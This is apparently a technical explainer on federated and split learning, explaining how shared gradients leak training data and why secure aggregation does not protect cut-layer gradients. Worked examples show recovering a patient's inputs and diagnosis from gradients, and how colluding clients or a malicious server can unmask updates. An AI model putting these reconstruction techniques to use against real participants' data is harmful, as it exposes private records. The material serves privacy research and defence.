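# Secure aggregation and gradient leakage in collaborative training: what it protects and what it does not

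## Federated and split learning, and how shared gradients leak data

Collaborative training fits one machine-learning model to data that several parties hold but do not want to pool, or legally cannot. Hospitals with patient records are the standard example. The parties keep their raw data and exchange values computed from it, mostly gradients. These gradients can leak the data, although most people in the field long believed they were safe to share. One of the main remedies is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many participants' messages and nothing else about them. How much this helps depends on which messages go into the sum.

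A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on a given example. The gradient of the loss holds one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the loss and working back through the layers one at a time. Training uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many thousands of times.

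### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term federated learning for joint training in which each client, such as a phone, trains a copy of the whole model on its own data and sends back only an update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round. The server picks some of the available clients, which download the current weights and a training program, and each computes an update from its own data. The server collects an aggregate of the updates and uses it to change the shared model.

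On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. By 2019, Google and Apple were training parts of their Gboard and QuickType keyboards this way. When the clients are organisations, there are usually only 2 to 100, which makes it harder to hide any one client's contribution among the others.

In the simplest version, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient per round. Write gₖ for the gradient of client k, averaged over its nₖ examples, n for the number of examples across all clients, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The server then computes

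new weights = old weights − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ

In a second version, FedAvg, each client takes many small steps on its own data before sending its weights to the server, which averages them. A client with 600 examples that goes over them five times in batches of 50 takes 60 steps per round. The extra steps are meant to save bandwidth, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with one step per round.

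A client has the same privacy whether it returns weights or a gradient. The server knows the weights it sent out, so after a single local step it can subtract the returned weights from them and divide by η to get gₖ. After many local steps, the same calculation gives a sum of gradients computed at slightly different weights. This sum reveals the client's data less clearly, but it still depends only on that client's data. The term client update covers both cases.

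The server's formula uses the individual gₖ only through their weighted sum, so training does not require the server to know any one of them. Secure aggregation therefore has the clients mask their updates so that the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

### Split learning

All of this assumes that every client holds complete examples. A phone has both the words its owner typed and the word that came next, so it can compute a loss on its own. The data is divided by example, or horizontally, so each client has different people's records with the same columns.

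Data can also be divided by feature, or vertically, so that the parties know different things about the same people. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from advertising. An online media platform shows its users a company's advertisements and charges the company whenever a user clicks and buys. The two want to train a model that predicts who will buy. The platform has the inputs, which are its viewing records, and the company has the purchase labels, because the purchases happen on its own site. Neither can compute a loss alone, so neither has a client update to send.

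Split learning avoids this by dividing one model's layers between the parties. The platform, called the *feature party*, takes the lower layers, and the company, called the *label party*, takes the upper layers. The boundary between them is the *cut layer*. Before training, the two parties run a private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure for finding the users they have in common, and line up their records. Each training step then goes as follows.

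1. The platform picks a batch of users, runs each user's viewing record through the lower layers and sends the company the outputs. These are the cut-layer activations, one vector per user (much of the literature says "smashed data").
2. The company runs the vectors through the upper layers, obtains a predicted probability of purchase for each user and compares it with what the user actually did. That gives the loss.
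3. The company works backwards through its own layers and adjusts them. At the cut it computes how each user's loss would change with that user's activations, and sends the result back. This is the cut-layer gradient, again one vector per user.
4. The platform continues the backward pass from the cut down through its own layers and adjusts those.

No viewing record and no purchase record has crossed the cut. Neither party has seen the other's weights either. For a yes-or-no label and the usual cross-entropy loss, though, the message in step 3 has a simple form:

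g = (p − y) · ∇h

Here p is the predicted probability, y is the label (1 for a purchase, 0 for none), and ∇h measures how sensitive the company's raw output is to the activations. The formula contains y, and Li and colleagues build attacks that recover it. The platform chose the batch, so it also knows which vector belongs to which user.

Split learning also works when data is divided by example, and medicine was an early use. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes three arrangements. In the simplest, each radiology centre runs its images through the lower layers and sends the activations and labels to a server, which holds the rest of the network. When the labels are sensitive, such as whether a patient has a disease, a U-shaped version keeps them at the centre, which runs the last few layers and computes the loss itself. In the third, a radiology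 centre and a pathology laboratory each run their own lower layers on data from the same patients, and the server joins the two sets of activations. Split learning suits small clinics mostly because each client does less computation. With 100 clients training an image classifier, each client's computation came to about 0.15 teraflops, against 29.4 under federated learning.

The drawback of split learning is that clients have to take turns with the server while the others sit idle. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) introduces split federated learning, in which all clients work at once. A main server receives each client's activations and returns that client's cut-layer gradients, while a separate "fed server" averages the clients' lower layers as in federated learning. One training run therefore involves both updates that the fed server averages and per-example activations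 and gradients that each client exchanges with the main server.

### Why a gradient carries data

McMahan and colleagues noted a simple case of leakage in a footnote. Suppose a model's input records only which words occur in a text. The weights for a word the user never typed don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero, and the non-zero entries identify the words the user typed.

With ordinary numerical inputs the leak is just as direct. Take a single unit of a linear layer, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and then adds one more adjustable number, the bias b:

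z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with z. Raising the bias by a small amount raises z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is δ. Raising w₁ by a small amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, so the gradient for w₁ is δ·x₁, and likewise for the other weights. The weight gradient is therefore the bias gradient times the input, so anyone who has both can divide the first by the second to recover the input.

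Say the input is a patient aged 52, with a systolic blood pressure of 140, who smokes 10 cigarettes a day. The current weights are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, and the bias is −3, so z = 0.52 + 2.8 + 1 − 3 = 1.32. The correct answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, which makes δ = 1.32 − 1 = 0.32. The client sends these four numbers:

| | Age | Blood pressure | Cigarettes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
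| Gradient | 16.64 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Divided by the bias gradient | 52 | 140 | 10 | |

The second row is the patient's data, which the server recovered without needing the weights or the label. Because the server also has the weights, it can compute z = 1.32 and subtract 0.32 to recover the label.

An update provably cannot contain more information than the data behind it. Defenders of federated learning often point this out and add that an update usually contains much less. In the example above, the update contained exactly as much information as the data, so the limit gave no protection.

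The division fails when the bias gradient is zero. This happens if the model already fits the example perfectly, or if the unit's value passes through a ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, and the example makes that value negative. A layer usually has hundreds of units, and the attacker needs only one with a nonzero bias gradient. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, prove that the input to any fully connected layer (one in which every unit has a weight for every input) can be computed from the gradients, whatever comes before or after the layer, so long as the loss responds to at least one of the layer's outputs. If the layer is deep in the network, the attacker recovers the intermediate representation that reached it. In a network made only of fully connected layers, the attacker can repeat the step layer by layer back to the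 original record.

Averaging over a batch can blend patients together. Suppose the batch has a second patient, aged 32, with a blood pressure of 150, who does not smoke and whose correct answer is 0. The same weights give z = 0.32, so δ is again 0.32. The client now sends the average of the two gradients, and division returns a nonexistent patient aged 42 with a blood pressure of 145 who smokes five cigarettes a day. The blend is even only because the two errors are equal. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, each example counts in proportion to its own bias gradient, so one with a bias gradient of zero does not count at all. If only one patient in the batch activates a particular ReLU unit, that unit's gradients still reveal all of that patient's inputs. Averaging therefore gives some protection, but it depends on the examples overlapping in every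 unit the attacker can inspect.

Image networks rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so for deep networks *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) replaces the division with a search. The attack starts from a random dummy input and label, computes the gradient this pair would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the pair until its gradient matches the observed one. Larger batches make the search harder because the attacker must recover many examples from one averaged gradient. The optimiser also lacks a clear direction, Zhu and colleagues suggest, because N examples can appear in N! different orders that all fit equally well.

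All such reconstruction is called gradient inversion. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces its spread from single images to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to language models. However, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) finds that search-based inversion is unlikely to work against modern image models, even at batch size one.

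### Who is looking, and how they behave

In this literature, "the server" means whoever controls the server machine, whether legitimately or through a break-in, and "a client" likewise means whoever controls a client machine. What each party can try to infer depends on the information it receives.

| Observer | What it receives | What it might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Server in federated learning | Every client's update, every round | Clients' inputs and labels |
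| Another client in federated learning | The shared model in each round it joins | Something about the other clients' combined data |
| Label party in split learning | Cut-layer activations, one vector per example | The features |
| Feature party in split learning | Cut-layer gradients, one vector per example | The labels |

Some designs blur these roles. In split federated learning, the main server has the role of the label party, and the fed server acts as an ordinary federated server that receives updates only for the lower layers. Zhu and colleagues also consider training without a server, where participants send gradients directly to their neighbours, so another client sees what a server otherwise would.

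An attacker's conduct matters as much as its position. An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it legitimately receives. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) gave an early warning about gradients in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointing out that an earlier scheme for joint training could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. In Geiping and colleagues' threat model, the server may store each user's updates and process them separately, but it may not change the architecture to suit the attack or send out weights that are not the real shared model. The curious feature party in Li and colleagues' model likewise may not send false activations or choose which examples go into a batch to improve its guesses.

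A *malicious* party does not keep to these limits. For instance, a malicious server can send out weights crafted so that a chosen unit responds to only one example in the batch, deliberately producing what happened by luck in the two-patient example. The honest-but-curious model fits a company that runs the software as advertised and keeps the logs, but it describes an intruder poorly. A guarantee that holds against an honest-but-curious party may therefore be worth little against a malicious one.

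Avent and colleagues say that basic federated learning offers no formal guarantee of privacy. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) classes both federated and split learning as methods that help privacy but are not privacy-preserving by themselves. The division that exposed the 52-year-old patient worked because the server had that one client's gradient. With secure aggregation, the server gets only a total over many clients. The next question is whether revealing only sums stops the leak.

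## How secure aggregation works and what it guarantees

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) made it practical to mask client updates on phones, which have slow connections, cannot contact each other directly and often go offline before the protocol finishes. Much of the later work refines this protocol or tries to avoid its overhead.

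### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold the updates 3, 5 and 9. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 100, so 114 becomes 14 and −17 becomes 83. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask between 0 and 99 that the server does not know. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 40, clients 1 and 3 on 71, and clients 2 and 3 on 18. Within each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

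| | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | +40 +71 | 14 |
| Client 2 | 5 | −40 +18 | 83 |
| Client 3 | 9 | −71 −18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 0 | 117, which becomes 17 |

When the server adds the three messages, it gets the true total because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing about client 1's update from that client's message alone, because for every possible update there are masks that turn it into 14, and all of them are equally likely. The numbers have to wrap around at 100 because otherwise an unusually large message would suggest a large update.

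A real update can have millions of entries, and each entry gets its own mask. Before masking, clients round the entries to whole numbers in a fixed range, and the modulus is large enough that the sum of the rounded updates cannot wrap around. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and sends that number as one more masked entry. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

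### Agreeing on masks through the server

If each pair of phones exchanged a full-length mask, a phone would have to send every other phone as much data as its whole update. The phones also have to communicate through the server, which must not learn the masks. Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard technique, solves both problems.

Client 1 picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ. Here g is a publicly known element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a feasible way to get from gᵃ back to a. Client 2 does the same with a secret b. Client 1 raises client 2's public value to the power a, client 2 raises client 1's to the power b, and both arrive at the same result:

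(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

The server relays gᵃ and gᵇ but cannot feasibly compute gᵃᵇ from them. The two clients turn gᵃᵇ into a short seed and feed it to a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone without the seed. This gives them a shared mask of any length after each sends only one short public key. But the masks are no longer truly random, so the updates stay hidden only as long as nobody can break the key agreement or the generator.

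### When a phone drops out

Suppose client 3 agrees on its masks and then loses its connection. The server receives 14 and 83, which add up to 97, although the two remaining updates add up to 8. The extra 89 is the sum of the masks 71 and 18, which client 3 never subtracted. The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for these masks, but either might drop out before answering. The server would then have to request that client's masks too, and more clients could drop out during each new round.

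Each client therefore prepares for dropouts by splitting its secret key into pieces called shares, using Shamir's secret sharing, and giving one share to every other client. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, but t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, the secret can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share as another point on that line. Two points determine the line, but one point alone is consistent with any secret. Higher thresholds use curves in the same way. If client 3 drops out, the server collects t shares of its key, rebuilds the key and recomputes the masks 71 and 18.

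This repair creates a new leak. If client 3 is only slow, its message, 20, may arrive after the server has rebuilt client 3's key. The server can then add back 71 and 18 to get 109, and so recover client 3's update of 9. A malicious server could do the same by falsely declaring that client 3 had dropped out.

To close the leak, each client adds a second mask from a private seed that it generates alone, and it splits this seed into shares as well. Let the private masks be 25, 60 and 7, so that the three messages become 39, 43 and 27. After the messages are in, the server can ask the other clients for one of two things about client 3:

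- If client 3's message arrived, they send shares of its private seed. The server does the same for clients 1 and 2, adds the three messages to get 109, subtracts the private masks, which add up to 92, and is left with 17.
- If client 3 dropped out, they send shares of its key. The server removes 71 and 18 from the total, along with the private masks of clients 1 and 2, and is left with 8.

An honest client never sends both kinds of share for the same client. If the server has rebuilt client 3's key and the late message of 27 then arrives, adding back 71 and 18 gives 16. That is client 3's update plus a private mask the server does not know, so the update could still be anything. With both kinds of share, the server could also rebuild the private mask, 7, and subtract it to get the update.

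One run of the full protocol goes as follows.

1. Each client creates two key pairs, one for the pairwise masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. The server passes the public keys around.
2. Each client generates a private seed and splits both the seed and its mask key into shares. It encrypts one share of each for every other client and sends them through the server, which cannot read them.
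3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose masked updates arrived, and the clients sign that list.
5. The remaining clients send seed shares for everyone on the list and key shares for those who dropped out after step 2. The server removes the leftover masks and reads the sum.

The signatures in step 4 matter only against a malicious server, which might tell some clients that client 3 survived and others that it dropped out. Each client waits until it has seen t signatures on the same list before it releases any shares. Let n be the number of clients and c the number that collude with the server. Honest clients sign only one list, while colluding clients can sign two, so the server can gather at most n + c signatures in total. Two conflicting lists need 2t. The trick therefore fails whenever

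2t > n + c

With 100 clients, 33 of them colluding, a threshold of 67 is just enough: the server needs 134 signatures and can get 133.

The signatures also require a trusted directory that links each signing key to its client. Without one, a malicious server could pose as every other participant, receive all the shares a real client sends and unmask that client's update.

### The exact guarantee

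Bonawitz and colleagues prove that even if the server pools its information with some clients, it learns nothing about the other clients' updates beyond what their sum implies. Their proof uses a simulator, a program that is given only the colluding clients' updates and the sum of everyone else's. The simulator produces a complete fake record of what the server and colluding clients would have seen, and no feasible computation can distinguish it from a real one. The colluders therefore can't work out anything from the real messages that they couldn't have worked out from their own updates and the sum.

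For honest-but-curious parties, the proof requires fewer than t colluding clients. If fewer than t masked updates arrive, the colluders do not learn a sum. Against a malicious server, the proof requires the inequality above, the signatures and the directory, and it models a hash function as perfectly random. The sum then always includes at least t − c honest clients. Clients who collude without the server learn nothing about the others, whatever the threshold.

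With 100 clients and a malicious server acting alone, a threshold of 51 is enough, and every sum covers at least 51 clients. Guarding against 33 colluding clients as well raises the threshold to 67, so every sum includes at least 34 honest clients. A run then fails if more than 33 clients drop out, compared with 49 at the lower threshold.

Collusion can still expose an update without breaking a single mask. In the three-client example, suppose clients 1 and 2 tell the server that their updates were 3 and 5. The server computes

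17 − 3 − 5 = 9

and has client 3's update. This does not contradict the proof, which lets the colluders learn the sum of everyone else's updates. Here "everyone else" is one client. In a sum over a thousand clients, 999 colluders could do the same to the last one. The size of the group that hides a client is therefore the number of honest clients in the sum, which may be far smaller than the number of participants.

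### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not limit what the server can infer from the sum. If the server knows that each of the three updates lies between 0 and 9, it can infer from a total of 27 that all three are 9. Bonawitz and colleagues give a more realistic case, a keyboard model whose updates show which words people have typed. From the sum, the server learns that at least one client typed a given word, but not which one. This protects clients well when the word is common, but poorly when it is an unusual surname that only one participant would plausibly type. Adding noise to the updates can limit such inferences, but masking does not.

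The protocol also does not check that inputs are correct, and the masks hide false updates from the server. The server can spot an absurd total and start again with other clients, but it may not notice a client that doubles its real values. A client could in principle attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a number lies in the permitted range without revealing it. In 2017, one such proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol. A hostile client can also make the whole run fail by sending malformed messages that cause enough other clients to quit.

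Secure aggregation also does not hide who participates. The server relays every message, so it knows who joined and who dropped out, and it sends lists of participants to the clients. If a training run recruits only patients with a particular disease, taking part is itself sensitive information.

### Cheaper protocols and actual use

Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol adds little traffic when the model is large. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per update, each client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its update unmasked. Computation is the bigger burden, because each client has to generate a full-length mask for every other client. When clients drop out, the server must also regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with each remaining client. In tests with 500 clients and 100,000 entries, the server needed about 2 seconds of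 computing time when no clients dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes this mask reconstruction as a major obstacle to involving more clients.

Each client can reduce overhead by sharing masks with only a few others, its neighbours, but the choice of neighbours affects privacy. If clients 1 and 2 shared masks only with each other, and clients 3 and 4 did the same, the masks would cancel within each pair and the server could learn each pair's sum instead of only the total. If all of a client's neighbours collude with the server, its pairwise masks give it no protection.

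*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) shows that the number of neighbours each client needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of clients. Against an honest-but-curious server, the protocol can handle a billion clients with the same overhead per client as the 2017 protocol has with a thousand. A second version covers a server that distributes the keys honestly but may cheat afterwards. With 10,000 clients, each client needs to communicate with only 3% of the others to guarantee that its update is added to at least 5,000 more, even if 5% of clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out.

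Clients in these protocols still have to wait for one another, because they must exchange keys before anyone can send a masked update. If phones become available at a rate of 10 per second, gathering 10,000 takes over a quarter of an hour, by which time the first may have gone offline. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) removes the wait by using encryption that lets the server add up encrypted updates without reading them. Each client sends its encrypted update in a single message and is finished. A small committee then supplies a key that decrypts only the total. For updates with 100,000 entries, a client uploads less than 500 kilobytes. The design changes who has to be trusted, because any number of clients may be corrupt but a majority of the committee must not collude with the server. *DisAgg*, a 2026 protocol, has a committee of clients add up the updates itself.

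Use of secure aggregation has lagged behind the research. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes a Google service that combines updates inside an isolated system and relies mainly on access controls and code reviews to keep staff from accessing individual updates. The service adds secure aggregation as an extra layer "when so configured". *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, from Google Research, reports that Google has also used secure aggregation with added noise to train Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select.

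Google has turned to trusted hardware to collect statistics about how people use their devices. This hardware is a sealed-off part of a processor that lets outsiders verify which program is running inside. InfoQ (2025) reported that Gboard was using such a system to discover new words in more than 900 languages. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say that Google has run two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that its spread has been limited because phones must stay online through several rounds. They describe a one-message protocol, similar in kind to Willow, that runs inside trusted hardware. Researchers regularly find ways to extract data from such hardware, and the protocol's encryption is meant to protect individual contributions if that happens. Google plans to use the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features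 work. Because this use is for analytics, it is little evidence of how often model training uses secure aggregation.

### Recorded updates and future code-breaking

A server can store the public keys and masked updates from a run and attack them years later. By the end of the run, the protocol has given it the private seed of every client in the sum, so only the pairwise masks still hide the individual updates. If the server can break the key agreement behind those masks, it can recover the updates.

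Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype used Diffie–Hellman on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and the public wording does not settle whether P-256 is affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US National Security Agency's advice that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already recommended larger curves before the discovery.

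NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its newer post-quantum standards, which include a method of key agreement. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) explain in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that a separate result that week about those standards makes no practical difference. Switching to the new standards would protect future runs but not masked updates that someone has already recorded. Another option is to give clients truly random masks in advance, which would leave no key agreement to break. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026) work out in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* how much communication and randomness this approach requires when clients drop out.

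### From a hidden update to private data

Even if the cryptography holds, the proof establishes only that the server learns a sum and nothing else about the updates that went into it. To conclude that training reveals little about any one person's data, one needs four further premises:

1. Every message that depends on private data enters the sum.
2. A sum of many updates reveals little about any one of them.
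3. Further sums and the finished model add little.
4. Whoever reads the sum does not control what goes into it.

Bonawitz and colleagues' proof does not establish any of these. The first depends on where the training system sends its messages, and in split learning the cut-layer gradients go directly from one party to the other. The second depends on the model, the data and the number of honest clients, as the total of 27 illustrated. The third falls outside the proof, which covers one run at a time. If client 3 skips the next run and the other two send the same updates again, the server gets 8 and can subtract it from 17 to find client 3's update. The fourth can fail even when every mask cancels correctly, because the server chooses the weights from which clients compute their updates and could, for example, send different weights to different clients.

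## Why cut-layer gradients fall outside secure aggregation

Secure aggregation of model parameters does not stop an adversary who sees each client's cut-layer gradients. Its protection depends on every message derived from private data entering the sum, and in split learning these gradients never do. A more careful implementation would not fix this, because the problem comes from the arithmetic of training.

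### Why the sum comes too late

Take a batch of B examples. For example i, let gᵢ be the cut-layer gradient, and let Jᵢ be the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the example's cut-layer activations would change with each client-side weight. By the chain rule, multiplying the two gives that example's gradient for the client-side weights. Training then averages over the batch:

gradient of the client-side weights = (1/B) · Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ gᵢ

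The raised T means that the table's rows and columns change places, so that the result has one number per weight.

In two-party split learning, the label party can compute the cut-layer gradient gᵢ because it has the label and the upper layers. Only the feature party can compute the Jacobian Jᵢ, which depends on the example's input and the lower layers. Neither party can compute the product of the two alone, so the label party has to send each gᵢ to the feature party before the products can be summed. The feature party could in theory send its Jacobians to the label party instead, but in a linear layer they consist of the input values, so this would reveal the raw records.

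Suppose a clinic holds the records of the two patients from the earlier example, aged 52 and 32, and a hospital holds their diagnoses. The clinic's part of the model is one linear unit, so each patient has a single activation. The Jacobian entry for the age weight is the patient's age. The hospital computes cut-layer gradients of −0.8 for the older patient and 0.2 for the younger. It could send these as they are, swap them, or replace both with their average.

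| The hospital sends | The clinic's gradient for the age weight |
|---|---|
| −0.8 and 0.2 | (52 · (−0.8) + 32 · 0.2) / 2 = −17.6 |
| 0.2 and −0.8 | (52 · 0.2 + 32 · (−0.8)) / 2 = −7.6 |
| −0.3 and −0.3 | (52 · (−0.3) + 32 · (−0.3)) / 2 = −12.6 |

Only −17.6 is correct. The average would be enough for the bias, because its Jacobian entry is 1 for every patient, but not for a weight that multiplies an input.

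The correct gradients also reveal the diagnoses. Suppose the model gave both patients a probability of 0.2, and the hospital's raw output rises one for one with the activation. The older patient's gradient of −0.8 is then 0.2 − 1, and the younger patient's gradient of 0.2 is 0.2 − 0, so the older patient has the disease and the younger does not. Sending the average, −0.3, for both would hide the diagnoses, but it would also push both patients' activations in the same direction, when the lower layers are supposed to learn to tell the two apart.

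Li and colleagues make the same point about a whole batch. The label party sends a matrix with one row per example, and each row describes how the loss changes with that example's activations. The feature party needs each row matched to its example to compute correct gradients for its weights, so the label party can't average or shuffle the rows first. Li and colleagues use this to explain why they do not measure label leakage with differential privacy, which hides whether an example took part in an aggregate. Here the message is not an aggregate, and the feature party already knows which examples took part because it chose the batch.

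Secure aggregation has the same problem with cut-layer gradients. It adds vectors whose entries mean the same thing for every client. Entry 7 of any client's update concerns weight 7, whereas entry 7 of a cut-layer gradient concerns one patient's seventh activation. The newer protocols have not changed this. *DisAgg* also aggregates client updates, so that the server learns only their aggregate.

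*TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) states that secure aggregation protects model updates from an honest-but-curious server, but that this protection does not extend to the activations and gradients of split learning. Batbaatar and Yoon are promoting a competing design, but the chain rule supports their claim.

The argument assumes that the parties want exact gradients and exchange readable numbers. Cryptographic techniques such as secret sharing let the parties multiply numbers that neither of them sees, but these techniques replace the messages at the cut, whereas secure aggregation of the weights leaves those messages unchanged.

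### Who sees the gradient in each arrangement

How much harm a visible cut-layer gradient does depends on who receives it and whose secret it carries.

| Arrangement | Who computes the cut-layer gradient | Who receives it | What secure aggregation would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, one with the labels and one with the features | Label party | Feature party | Nothing |
| A server that holds the labels, with clients taking turns | Server | The client that owns the example | Nothing |
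| U-shaped, with the last layers at the client | Client at the upper cut, server at the lower cut | Server at the upper cut, client at the lower cut | The clients' first and last layers, if several clients average them |
| Split federated learning | Main server | The client that owns the example | The client-side weights |

With two parties, each half of the model has a single owner, so secure aggregation has no copies to average. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but it doesn't hide the gradients from the feature party, which is the adversary here and needs to read them to train its layers.

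When a server holds the labels, it computes the gradients from activations and labels that clients have already sent it. The gradient it returns to a client concerns that client's own example, whose label the client knows. The main danger is that the server will reconstruct the inputs from the activations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the simplest version, in which the server sends back only the cut-layer gradients. The client then passes its lower layers to the next client, so there is again nothing to sum. Training all the clients at once does not in itself merge these messages. In *Importance-Aware Feature Sparsification for Wireless Split Learning* (2026), which covers such parallel training, the server still sends each client its own gradient separately.

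The U-shaped form, in which the client keeps the labels and the last few layers, has two cuts. At the upper cut, the client sends the server a gradient for each example. The server backpropagates it through the middle layers and returns a gradient at the lower cut. For a binary label, the upper-cut gradient is (p − y) times a sensitivity. The labels stay at the client, but the server receives gradients computed from them, which puts it in the position of Li and colleagues' curious feature party. If many clients train this way and average their first and last layers, secure aggregation can hide each client's copy of those layers, but the server still receives a separate upper-cut gradient for each example.

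Split federated learning comes closest to an arrangement that secure aggregation could protect, because the fed server averages the clients' lower layers. But that average doesn't include the clients' exchanges with the main server, which are far more frequent. *Federated Split Learning with Improved Communication and Storage Efficiency* (2025) describes the usual schedule, in which clients exchange activations and gradients with the main server for every batch but upload their lower layers only after going through all their data. A client with 600 examples would send 600 activation vectors and receive 600 cut-layer gradients for each set of weights it contributes to the average.

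In the basic version that Thapa and colleagues describe, the main server also receives the labels. Clients that do not want to share them can use a U-shaped variant, but then they send the server gradients computed from the labels.

Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a survey of published attacks in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*. They find that attacks work across the plain, U-shaped and hybrid forms because all of them exchange activations or gradients, and that the differences in structure do not protect enough. They see a greater risk of label exposure in the U-shaped and split federated forms, where data passes between the parties more often. They also list secure aggregation among the defences that become more practical with many clients, which is consistent with the table if the defence is understood to cover the averaged weights.

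### What hiding the client-side weights achieves

Secure aggregation is still useful in split federated learning. Without it, the fed server sees each client's update for the lower layers. If the first of those layers is fully connected, the fed server can recover inputs by the same division that exposed the 52-year-old patient. Secure aggregation prevents this by masking the updates.

Secure aggregation may also hinder the main server by keeping it from reading individual client updates. Knowing the layers that produced the activations helps in reconstructing the inputs, and the updates would give the server that knowledge. Without them, it has only the activations. Thapa and colleagues argue that the main server is very unlikely to infer the inputs or the client-side weights when the client's fully connected layers are large, though they concede that the risk can be high when the client's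 part of the network is small.

Secure aggregation hides each client's weights but reveals their sum. The fed server therefore has the average, which it sends to every client as the starting point for the next round. This means the fed server and all the clients know the exact weights used for the first batch of a round. For later batches, each client's weights have moved away from the average by some number of training steps. The main server also learns the starting weights if the fed server or any client shares the average with it.

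Thapa and colleagues suggest that the main server could average the weights itself, without a second server, by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. If only the clients can decrypt the result, the server never sees the average. Standard secure aggregation would reveal the average to the server, giving it a close copy of every client's lower layers.

One recent attack appears to need such a copy. *Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) studies a U-shaped system in which clients' first and last layers are averaged each round and an honest-but-curious server runs the middle layers. The server has images similar to the clients' own. It trains an inversion network to turn the outputs of a client's first layers back into images, then applies it to the activations the client sends and obtains recognisable reconstructions. The paper assumes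 that the server knows the architecture of the client's first layers, but its training formula runs the server's images through the client's actual first layers, so the attack as written needs those weights or something close to them. Withholding the averaged weights from the server that receives the activations would make the attack harder, but masking the individual weights and then publishing their average would do little to prevent it.

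Adding noise to the weights has a similar limit. In Thapa and colleagues' design, each client obtains differential privacy by adding noise to its gradients before sending its update to the fed server. They say that this noise affects the activations somewhat after the first pass through the data but does not stop them from leaking to the main server, so they add separate noise inside the client's layers.

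Attacks on the data exposed at the cut can still fail. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (Akter, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that averages the clients' lower layers while activations and gradients cross the cut unprotected. The attacker tried to tell from a patient's activations, a vector of 32 numbers, whether that patient had been in the training data. With no defence in place, the attack scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on three clinical datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

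This is weak reassurance, because the attacker was a simple logistic regression and, on the intensive-care dataset, the clinical model predicted little better than chance. Akter and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker, a larger model or a different cut could change the result. The test also left out the cut-layer gradients and covered only membership inference. In this system the server computes the loss, so it already has the patients' outcomes.

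### Batches of one

When a batch holds a single example, the average gradient is that example's own gradient. The label party can send it with no loss of accuracy, but averaging hides nothing.

For one example, the client's gradient for its own weights is Jᵀg. No other examples are mixed in, which makes this the easiest case for inverting a fully connected layer. Secure aggregation over many clients therefore helps protect the client-side weight gradients most in this setting, even though it does nothing to protect the cut-layer gradient.

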